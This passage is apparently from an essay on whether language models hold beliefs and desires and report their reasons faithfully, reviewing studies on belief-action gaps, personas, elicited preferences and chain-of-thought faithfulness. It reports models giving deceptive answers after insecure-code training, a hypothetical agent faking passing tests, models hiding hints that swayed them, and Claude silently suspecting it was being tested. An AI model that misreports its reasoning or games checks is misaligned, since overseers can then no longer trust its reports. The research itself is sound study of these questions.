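These results are good evidence for belief as interpretationists understand it. The predictions meet Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria for explanations by beliefs, because they are accurate, cover varied circumstances and are easy to derive. The results don't settle the matter for representationalists, because the prompts asked for reasoning before each answer. A model might therefore have worked out the probability again from the same file each time, with no single state producing all 16 answers. Block's machine would also pass the same test if its programmers had chosen consistent replies.

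### When models act against their stated confidence

Other researchers have found that models often act against their stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models about future events, such as whether a leading AI company would reach a certain revenue. In separate prompts, they gave the models the odds from a forecasting site and asked them to bet. The most consistent model took the side its own confidence favored in no more than 79% of its bets, and some strong models, including those from the GPT series, took the opposite side in most of theirs.

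A mistake about betting could explain part of this. Suppose a model estimates that an event is 60% likely and the market puts it at 80%. The model should bet against the event, because the market's probability is higher than its own, but a naive bettor might bet on it because it is more likely than not. Pal and colleagues confirmed that nearly all the models could bet on the correct side of a fair coin, but neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so that test could not detect this mistake. The models also tended to choose the same sides under two different betting goals, which suggests they were following some rule.

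The mismatch was milder in two other tests. When models could use a search tool to check trivia answers, most searched more often when they were less confident, but for some, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. When a user told models an answer was wrong, they sometimes gave up answers they had been confident in and defended others they had doubted. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in which models gave informative estimates of their confidence but mostly kept answering when heavy penalties for errors made it better to abstain.

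A subtler test checks whether a stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If the 30% reflects all the information behind those diagnoses, the disease should be about as common among those 40 as among the other 60. If 18 of the 40 have it (45%) but only 12 of the 60 (20%), the model was using information that its stated probability left out.

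Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran this test on four medical tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason at length and the other hardly at all. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but the discrepancies were small for the stronger models. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. In nine of the 16 combinations, the model's choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as its stated probability rose, and only one clearly broke this pattern.

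Yamin and colleagues did not need to assume how heavily the models weighed each kind of mistake. They note that passing their tests would not prove that a model holds the stated belief, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

### Incoherent probabilities

A model can act on its probabilities even if they are inconsistent with each other. If half of a group of patients exercise, and a model puts the risk of diabetes at 10% for those who do and 30% for those who don't, its estimate should be 20% for a patient in the group whose exercise habits aren't given. Yamin and colleagues found that models often broke this rule, including some that did well on the tests of decisions.

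Bayes' theorem sets a further standard, since it specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to update on evidence. With some, the changes were close to what the theorem requires, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' starting assumptions about the world were wrong. Similarly, a doctor who misjudges how common a disease is might do better by trusting her habits than by calculating from her own estimate.

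*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' theorem more closely. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), probabilities from separate conversations frequently broke basic rules of probability, but stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. This might mean that beliefs form separately in each conversation, or just that a model can see its earlier answers and keep to them.

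Decisions can be predicted even from incoherent beliefs. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 50% chance has made a mistake, but she may still take an umbrella whenever her figure for rain is high. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) makes a related distinction between acting on a stated probability and having an accurate one. A gambler, for example, can bet exactly in line with his beliefs and lose everything because they are false.

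### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their models, in how they measure belief and in what they count as a failure.

| Study | Models | Measure of belief | What counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | One confidence estimate at a time | Acting as that estimate recommends |
| Yamin and colleagues | Two versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | One stated probability | Decisions that reveal nothing further about the patient, and that shift with the probability |
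| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | A number inferred from several answers | Answers that one number predicts |

Differences between models explain a good deal. Pal and colleagues tested older systems, and the weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested were also hard to predict. But capability doesn't explain everything, because Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

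The choice of measure also matters. Suppose a model says an event is 60% likely but always turns down bets at odds that should attract anyone more than 33% confident. Pal and colleagues would count this as a contradiction. In Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, the formula would be fitted to the model's higher threshold for betting and would predict its refusals correctly. Smolin and Wilder compare this to people, who also turn beliefs into numbers and actions imperfectly. Pal and colleagues accept that their methods of measuring confidence gave different results, so perhaps none of them measured the belief that the models acted on. They think it equally possible that the models had no fixed confidence.

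The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder put all the relevant facts in the prompt and asked for one decision, whereas a bettor also has to interpret a market price. Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned before answering, while Pal and colleagues often measured confidence from a one-letter reply. Reasoning may make models' actions match their beliefs more closely, but the evidence is mixed, because telling models to answer briefly slightly improved their consistency in the test where users challenged them.

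The findings are therefore mostly compatible. Strong recent models usually act as a degree of belief would predict, at least in simple decisions, but a single stated probability is an imperfect guide to that belief. No one has yet run all these tests on the same models, so it is unclear how much each difference between the studies contributes to their differing results.

### Predicting a decision and changing it

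Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* but never changed it. Its value differed between patients because their files differed, and changing a file is not the same as changing a belief directly. The study therefore shows that a model with a higher *z* tends to answer "yes", but not that raising *z* alone would turn a "no" into a "yes".

An experiment on a simpler task suggests that such an intervention may be difficult. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. In a few cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into the wall anyway. The researchers could use probes to read facts about the maze from the model's activations, but editing those activations during its reasoning gave them only limited control over its next move. When they gave the model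 reasoning text from a different decision, its move followed the new text.

The transplanted text is not a clean test of belief, because it may include a plan such as "go left", which would influence the move directly. The edits may have had only a weak effect because the model relies on a different representation from the one the probe found. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) answers this objection for its own experiments with strategic games by showing, without relying on a probe, that the models also failed to act well on beliefs they had already put into words. But a model that uses a belief badly may still use it to some extent, and the Othello edits and the implanted beliefs showed that models sometimes do.

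The study provides even less evidence about desire. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt supplied the threshold or the payoffs, so a model that screened more patients when told that missed cases were especially harmful was following instructions. It may not have cared about missed cases itself, just as a loan officer who applies her bank's cut-off may not care about defaults.

### One model, many conversations

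The same trained network can take part in thousands of conversations at once, each with different text, and may reach different conclusions about the same person in different ones. So "the model's belief" may not belong to a single thing, as the discussion so far has assumed.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's written reasoning affects the probability it gives, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

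That half does not include differences between patients, which come largely from their files. Smolin and Wilder also found that the model's answers to the 16 questions could be predicted usefully from answers that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same patient, but generally better from answers that followed the same piece. Conversations with the same model therefore tend to share beliefs, which partly diverge as each conversation goes on.

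In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for the believer, if there is one. They report that David Chalmers, who proposed logging a system's attitudes, rejects the obvious candidate, the trained model, because a model is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different settings. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between computers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may process many conversations at a time.

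The remaining candidate is what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers looks for something that processes the inputs, persists through the conversation, forms a unified system, and has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. Because some products switch between models in the middle of a conversation, he identifies the believer with a thread rather than a single virtual instance. A thread is a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the last.

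Beckmann and Butlin think switching models produces a new mind. As a model reads and writes, it stores some of its activations at each token, and later tokens draw on them. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have the words but not the plan, and might finish with "habit". If the same model resumed on another computer, it could rebuild nearly the same activations from the text. This is a good argument against attributing beliefs to the thread if beliefs are inner representations. An interpretationist could reply that the thread's behavior might remain predictable after the switch.

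### Roles and personas

The beliefs may instead belong to a character the model plays. Murray Shanahan, who warned against describing models with words like "believes", has also suggested, in work with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, that models play roles. As Beckmann and Butlin describe this view, a model can play a physician in one conversation and a Shakespearean villain in the next. The model is too unlike an agent to hold the beliefs, but the characters may be too short-lived to hold them either.

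Beckmann and Butlin reply that some characters are more stable than this suggests. Developers train models to play a helpful assistant across millions of conversations. Models can also acquire an "evil" character by accident. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. Beckmann and Butlin call such a stable set of beliefs, values and traits a persona. Other researchers have found directions in a model's activations that correspond to such traits, and have changed the model's character by altering its activations along them.

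Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activations can depend on its persona. Models that played a historical figure such as Darwin kept largely the same representations of truth, but the training that produced the "evil" persona altered them more. So a model that plays Darwin may only be pretending to believe what Darwin believed, while a change of persona may change what it treats as true.

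Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the stored activations sustain a persona. In a long conversation, a user had led Qwen3 32B to describe itself as conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations for its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it intervenes on the persona itself.

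Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider two more candidates for the mind, besides the virtual instance. The first is the part of a conversation during which a single persona is active, so a change of persona brings a new mind. This makes each mind more coherent, but the new mind begins with access to the old one's beliefs. The second is the persona itself, which counts as a single mind wherever the model adopts it. Two users could then tell the same mind contradictory things, and it would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person believing different things at different times. The comparison is strained, because a person who changes her view usually remembers the earlier one, while separate conversations normally share no memories. The second candidate also requires sharp boundaries between personas, and the evidence for these is still only partial.

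### What depends on who believes

Suppose a bank's model assesses the same applicant in two conversations and must approve anyone at least 80% likely to repay. In the first, its reasoning focuses on her short-term contract, and it estimates a 70% chance that she will repay and refuses her. In the second, it focuses on her savings, estimates an 85% chance and approves her. Someone might say of the refusal, "If it had believed that she was 85% likely to repay, it would have approved her." The meaning of this sentence depends on what "it" refers to.

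| Who holds the belief | What would have to be different | Which decisions could change |
|---|---|---|
| The running conversation | The judgement formed in the first conversation | The refusal |
| The persona in that conversation | The judgement formed while that persona was active | The refusal, if the persona was still active |
| The persona in every conversation | Something the persona tends to believe everywhere | Decisions wherever the model adopts it |
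| The trained model | Something stored in the weights | Decisions in any conversation |

The statement makes good sense if it is about the first conversation, and we could test it by changing the judgement made there. It makes little sense if it is about the trained model, because the model produced both judgements and its weights need not contain any opinion of this applicant. Someone could train the model to believe that people on short-term contracts usually repay, but that might change its decisions about many other people too. Applying the statement to the persona that appears in every conversation raises the same problem, since that persona would have judged her chances to be both 70% and 85%.

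The role-play account does not make the statement false either. Othello is a character, but it is still true that he would not have killed Desdemona if he had trusted her. A model's character differs from Othello in that the model's computations, rather than a playwright, determine what the character does. If those computations use a representation of the character's beliefs, changing that representation could change the decision, whether the beliefs belong to the model or only to the character.

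The running conversation is the best candidate for the holder of a judgement about one loan applicant, because the judgement forms there and the reasoning already written helps predict what follows. A belief that people on short-term contracts often default has to last from one applicant to the next, so it more plausibly belongs to the trained model, or to one of the model's personas if the belief changes when the persona does.

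## Do language models have desires that move them to act?

A language model's desires are harder to identify than its beliefs. Researchers know that Paris is in France, so they can train a probe on true and false statements about cities. To train a similar probe for desires, they would have to rely on what the model itself chooses or says.

A language model need not want what it was trained to do. Developers train it to predict the next word, but that objective is a quantity that a computer measures while it adjusts the weights, and the finished network need not contain any state that aims at it. Similarly, evolution favored ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Different desires can also lead to the same behavior during training. If raters reward answers they find helpful, a model that wants to help will do well, and so will a model that wants approval, or one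 that has picked up good habits and wants nothing. Their behavior would differ only in unusual cases, such as when a rater approves of a mistake. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise warn against confusing what a trained model values with the scores from a reward model, a separate network that rates the model's answers during training.

Another difficulty is that the prompt may have supplied the model's goal, as with the screening thresholds in the previous section. A loan officer who applies her bank's policy has her own reasons for doing so, such as keeping her job. A model might have only a general tendency to follow instructions. That tendency might itself count as a desire, but to find any others, researchers have to leave the goal out of the prompt.

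### One refusal, many possible desires

Even a person's choices don't reveal her desires unless we know something about her beliefs. Three loan officers, Anna, Beth and Clara, might consider the same applicant but disagree about how likely he is to repay and how much a gain or loss would matter.

| Officer | Belief in repayment | Gain | Loss | Expected utility of lending | The same, if she believed 85% |
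|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75% | 10 | 40 | 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 | 8.5 − 6 = +2.5 |
| Beth | 50% | 15 | 20 | 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 | 12.75 − 3 = +9.75 |
| Clara | 90% | 8.33 | 100 | 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 | 7.08 − 15 = −7.92 |

All three refuse. They would also respond in the same way to better terms. If a higher interest rate made the gain count for 50% more, lending would be worth 11.25 − 10 = +1.25 to each of them, and they would all lend. But "She would have lent if she had believed that repayment was 85% likely" is true of Anna and Beth and false of Clara, who is terrified of defaults. The same choices are therefore compatible with different state counterfactuals.

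The example assumes that the officers are rational. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which specifies what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behavior:

*p*(*R*) = π

Here π is the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. An observer who knows only π has to work out both *p* and *R*, and many pairs fit. Anna's policy fits a perfectly rational planner that wants only to do what Anna does. It also fits a planner that wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice by its own standards, as well as a planner that ignores its wants, in which case *R* could be anything.

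Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out these absurd-looking pairs. Once someone has described the behavior, specifying one of these pairs takes very little extra information, so each is about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. An observer therefore needs assumptions about how the agent's wants relate to its behavior, and cannot get them from the behavior itself. We infer what other people want by assuming that they are roughly like us, but that assumption is much less secure for a language model.

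Their result concerns behavior alone, so evidence about a model's internal states could still help. Researchers can also narrow the possibilities by establishing the belief first. Yamin and Tang, whose work on stated probabilities and decisions the previous section described, do this with colleagues in a separate paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for its probabilities and its choice, then calculate which costs would best explain the choice. If Anna says that repayment is 75% likely and still refuses, a default must matter to her more than three times as much as the gain. The method works only if the model acts on the probability it states, but models' decisions often reflect information that their stated probabilities leave out.

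### Preferences in forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues looked for desires that no prompt had supplied. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

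To turn these choices into utilities, they used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ, with a variance σ² that measures how much it varies. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, converts the result into a probability. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.0, a goldfish has 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.32. The formula gives Φ(0.8 / 0.8) = Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

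No set of utilities would fit a model that chose at random or had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster and a hamster to a parrot. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted the formula better, and that the largest had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. Larger models also gave a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

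Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might have denied these preferences if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and that developers should try to control these values directly.

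The choices are good evidence that the models have a stable ranking of outcomes, but a ranking is not the same as a desire. Someone who has given up alcohol can still rank wines consistently without wanting to drink any. The questions, including the one about the museum, ask for an opinion, and a model that answers "A" doesn't cause anyone to receive a parrot. The researchers also trained probes that could predict the utilities from a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses the utilities for anything except answering such questions.

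### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

If a model wants something, it should be willing to do something to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, would write better when a preferred outcome depended on it. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting political policies. They fitted a separate ranking for each model and kind of outcome, holding out 5% of the pairs for testing. The rankings predicted an average of 94% of the held-out choices, and at least 88% in every case.

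The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's work won. The prompt had two versions that differed only in this outcome. One offered something from the top third of the model's own ranking, such as saving 60 giant pandas, and the other offered something from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two resulting pieces was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

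The researchers compared 8,400 pairs in this way. More than half were ties, which they left out. In the rest, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time on average, which is no better than chance. None of the seven models did reliably better than chance on any of the four tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman made three more comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice the difference.

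| What the prompts compared | How often the first won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome and a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A request for great effort and no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" and "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome and no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Asking for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. For example, it made the incident reports about 66 words longer and gave the essays deeper arguments. Preferred outcomes did not reliably change any of these features. The harmful outcomes included research on biological weapons that would target particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for such a sponsor. Even after the researchers excluded those refusals, the work was worse than when the prompt named no outcome.

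Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices do not reveal desires that motivate models the way similar preferences motivate animals. They therefore argue that the disturbing preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern.

### Other explanations for the null result

The models had room to improve when they wrote for preferred outcomes. That writing was no better than their ordinary work, which they had easily surpassed when asked for effort. On some other tasks, models do already seem to be doing their best. Ackerman reports in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, that even a strong request for effort did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, which is why the researchers used writing tasks instead.

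The models' preferences might also have been too weak. If so, larger differences in utility should have had larger effects, but the researchers found no such trend. In a partial exception, the preferred side won 57.3% of the pairs with the very largest differences. According to Ackerman, this came entirely from the political policies, and the models seem to have done worse for policies they disliked rather than better for those they liked.

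Disbelief is harder to rule out. Extra effort is worth making for the sake of an outcome only if it could help bring the outcome about:

value of extra effort = increase in the chance of winning × chance that the sponsor pays × utility of the outcome

If a model thinks there is no sponsor, the second term is zero, so the product is zero however much the model cares about pandas. It would then behave just like a model that believes in the sponsor but doesn't care about pandas.

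When a reader of the post raised this possibility, Ackerman gave two replies. First, the harmful outcomes did affect the work, even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. Second, when the models were allowed to reason before writing, their reasoning rarely expressed suspicion and far more often took the offer at face value. The result was the same with or without this reasoning. Neither reply is conclusive. Training may have made models reluctant to write anything connected with biological weapons, whether or not they believe that a sponsor exists. A model can also leave a suspicion out of its reasoning. Anthropic's translations of activations suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without writing this. Using the same tool on these prompts would check more directly whether the models doubted the offer.

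No one has given people the same task, either. A professional translator might produce work of the same quality whether her fee went to pandas or to cockroaches, because she translates carefully out of habit and pride. If people showed no difference either, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether models have desires, since people certainly have them. Ackerman agreed that a human comparison would be useful but said that the study had no budget for one, and thought its main point stood regardless. That is true of the point about forced choices, because a model that ranks outcomes consistently won't necessarily work harder for the ones it ranks highly. But the post also recommends assuming that these models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do, and the experiment is too narrow to support that recommendation.

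The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results, since they told the models not to mention the sponsor and to focus solely on the topic. A model that follows instructions closely might take this as a reason to ignore the sponsor altogether. The request for effort was also an instruction, so the same tendency would explain why it worked so well.

### Choosing tasks and recommending charities

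Other experiments have found closer links between what models say they prefer and what they do. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models how motivated they were, from 0 to 100, to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. The models gave similar ratings when asked again. They gave high ratings to explaining code, for example, and low ratings to counting to a billion. In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models two tasks and told them to choose one and do it. The greater the difference between a model's ratings of the two, the more likely it was to choose the task it had rated higher. Reported motivation also correlated with the quality of the work, at about 0.33 for ratings given beforehand.

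The correlation with quality does not show that motivation improved the work, because the tasks were different. A model may do badly at counting to a billion because the task is impossible, and give it a low rating for the same reason. Ackerman similarly suggests in a comment on his post that a model's liking for a task may amount to a prediction of how well it will do. The models' choices are better evidence, but the researchers stopped each model once it had chosen, so it never had to do the task.

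Some of the models' motivation ratings seem to imitate people's. The models gave a high rating to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. Human participants expected people, but not language models, to like this task. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with participants' views of what would motivate a typical person and at 0.39 with their views of what would motivate a language model.

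Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a promise of $1,000 for success or a warning that the task was probably too difficult and that effort would make no difference. The promise raised reported motivation and made models more likely to choose the task, but it did not consistently improve their work. The warning lowered reported motivation, the likelihood of choosing the task, and the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman similarly found that discouraging text made the work worse but attractive rewards did little to improve it. Nahum and colleagues describe the added sentences as interventions on motivation, but the warning can also work as an instruction not to try hard, so it may worsen the work directly rather than by lowering motivation.

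*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared five models' preferences with their advice. The models first ranked 72 donation recipients. Then, in separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support. Rankings based on this advice closely matched the models' own rankings, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved recipients they had ranked lower. The prompts did not tell the models to act on their preferences, so a user could receive advice shaped by preferences she didn't know about.

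The effect almost disappeared when the models had to earn the donation. The researchers asked them to answer reading questions for a user who would donate her prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on more complex tasks that involved using tools, but that test was too small to detect a weak one.

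The three studies are compatible because they measure different things. Nahum and colleagues varied the task, so a model could choose what it was good at or what people tend to enjoy. In the donation study, the advice depended on which recipient the model judged better, and saying so required no extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied only what success would bring about. Slama and colleagues also found little or no effect when they did something similar with the reading questions. They suggest that training models to be helpful may overwhelm their other preferences, or that the preferences may be associations learned from text rather than goals.

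Preferences also fail to carry over between other kinds of decision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard questionnaires than in strategic games. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games. The models shifted toward maximizing their own payoff when the researchers hid the social context or used control vectors, which alter a model's activations directly. The control vectors come closest to changing a desire without changing the situation. To confirm that they do, researchers would have to show that the vectors change how much the model values money, not just how likely it is to give selfish answers.

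The donation advice still has two possible explanations. A model may want its favorite charity to receive the money, or it may want to answer well and believe that this charity is the better answer. One could test which is right by telling the model that the user always does the opposite of what it recommends. A model that wants its favorite to get the money should then recommend the other charity. But a strong commitment to honesty might prevent this, so the test would be informative mainly if the advice changed.

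### What does a chatbot want when it talks?

In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), the philosopher Keith Frankish argues that a chatbot has millions of beliefs and only one desire. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance to give language models the benefit of the doubt. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, where his bride was that day, and where a fan should go to see the wedding town. Its answers all fitted a belief that the wedding took place in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing that belief to ChatGPT.

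A belief alone doesn't lead anyone to speak, so Frankish asks what desire could have led ChatGPT to share this one. People inform and warn each other because they are social animals who need cooperation, but a language model has no needs that informing anyone would satisfy. He compares it to a chess computer. The simplest desire that makes sense of the computer's moves is a desire to play chess, not to feel the thrill of winning or to pass the time. Similarly, he suggests, a language model wants to play "the chat game", in which the player receives text and must produce a reply that would be cooperative by human standards. He describes such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

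This fits Zhou and Ackerman's results well. Someone who only wants to play a game will follow a new rule, such as "try harder" or "play a world-class essayist", and will not care what happens to the sponsor's money. It can also explain the donation advice, since naming the charity one believes to be better is a good move in the game. The harmful outcomes are harder to explain this way, though developers may have trained models to treat helping a harmful cause as a bad move.

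Frankish's view explains less about a model that does more than chat. He attributes a wider range of desires to people because their speech belongs to a much larger pattern of behavior. By that reasoning, if a coding agent revises its plan when a repair fails, we have grounds to attribute to it a desire to get the program working. His argument from needs is also open to doubt. Dennett's strategy starts with the desires a system ought to have given its needs, but the strategy is meant to be judged by its predictions, and a system could predictably pursue something it doesn't need.

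Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also approach the question as interpretationists in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). An interpretationist compares possible desires by what they predict the model will do. Wanting to predict the next word is a poor candidate. Frankish points out that to predict anything from this desire, we would need to attribute detailed beliefs about sequences of words, and by then we might as well reason from the model's design. Wanting to help the user and wanting to produce replies that seem cooperative are harder to tell apart, because they usually lead to the same reply. Their predictions differ when a model can appear helpful without helping. Suppose a coding agent cannot fix a program but could easily make the tests report success. An agent that wants to help should admit that it failed, while one that only wants to seem cooperative may claim to have succeeded.

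### Goals stored as text

Some agents have goals that are written down in readable text. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with ordinary software that keeps written records of the agent's observations, goals and plans. The software selects the relevant records and gives them to the model, which decides what to do next. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues created Smallville, a simulated town populated by such agents. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

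Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories would count this goal as a desire. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent's conversations fit this definition. An interpretationist would find it hard to make sense of those conversations without mentioning a party. Fodor required a representation that has meaning and affects behavior, and a written sentence in the agent's memory meets both conditions. The agent also meets Lewis's functionalist standard, since its software makes the records combine much as people expect beliefs and desires to combine.

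A few theories disagree. Some philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be true, so an agent without experiences would have no desires. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, such an agent would be at best a borderline case of a believer. Another version of functionalism defines mental states by the roles that scientists discover they play in human psychology, and an agent built from text files may be organized too differently to have them.

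Stored goals support state counterfactuals more clearly than anything in the experiments on preferences. An engineer could delete the sentence about the party, leave the agent's memories unchanged, and see whether it still invited anyone. One objection is that the sentence is just another instruction, because the language model receives it as part of a prompt. The sentence is an input to the language model, but it is an internal state of the larger system, which includes the files and the software that manages them. The larger system is the better candidate for having the desire, because it keeps the goal from day to day and uses it to make and revise plans.

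Storing a goal in a file also doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it. The language model has tendencies from training, and it might refuse to act on a harmful goal or put little effort into a dull one. We have to check whether the stored goal affects the agent's decision in each case. Suppose a bank's lending agent has a stored goal of keeping defaults below 3% and refuses an applicant. An engineer could change the figure to 5%, leave everything else alone and run the same application again, several times if the agent's answers vary. If the agent now usually approves the loan, the stored goal made a difference to the refusal. This would be true whether we said that the agent wanted fewer defaults or only that the bank did.

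## Can a language model report its own reasons correctly?

A lending model that is asked why it refused an applicant might answer that it was worried about her short-term contract and wanted to avoid a default. This sounds like a reason explanation, but a model trained on human writing could produce such a sentence whether or not it was true. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. They can test faithfulness by changing a factor and seeing whether the decision and the stated reason change together, or by checking whether someone who reads the explanation can predict the model's answers to altered cases.

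### Adding a hint and looking for it in the explanation

The first test comes from Miles Turpin and colleagues, in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in some prompts the right answer to every example was (A). Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that features like this systematically influenced the models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

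Young's own version shows how the test works. Suppose a model answers C to a question about viruses. Young asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model now answers B, Young counts the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it relies on the professor's opinion. The result is a rate:

faithfulness = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

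If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and the reasoning cites the hint in 12 of those, the rate is 12/30 = 40%. The other 70 answers don't count because there was no influence to report.

Researchers at Anthropic had used this design in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

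Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1 again. Their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. The rates also depended on the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
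| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

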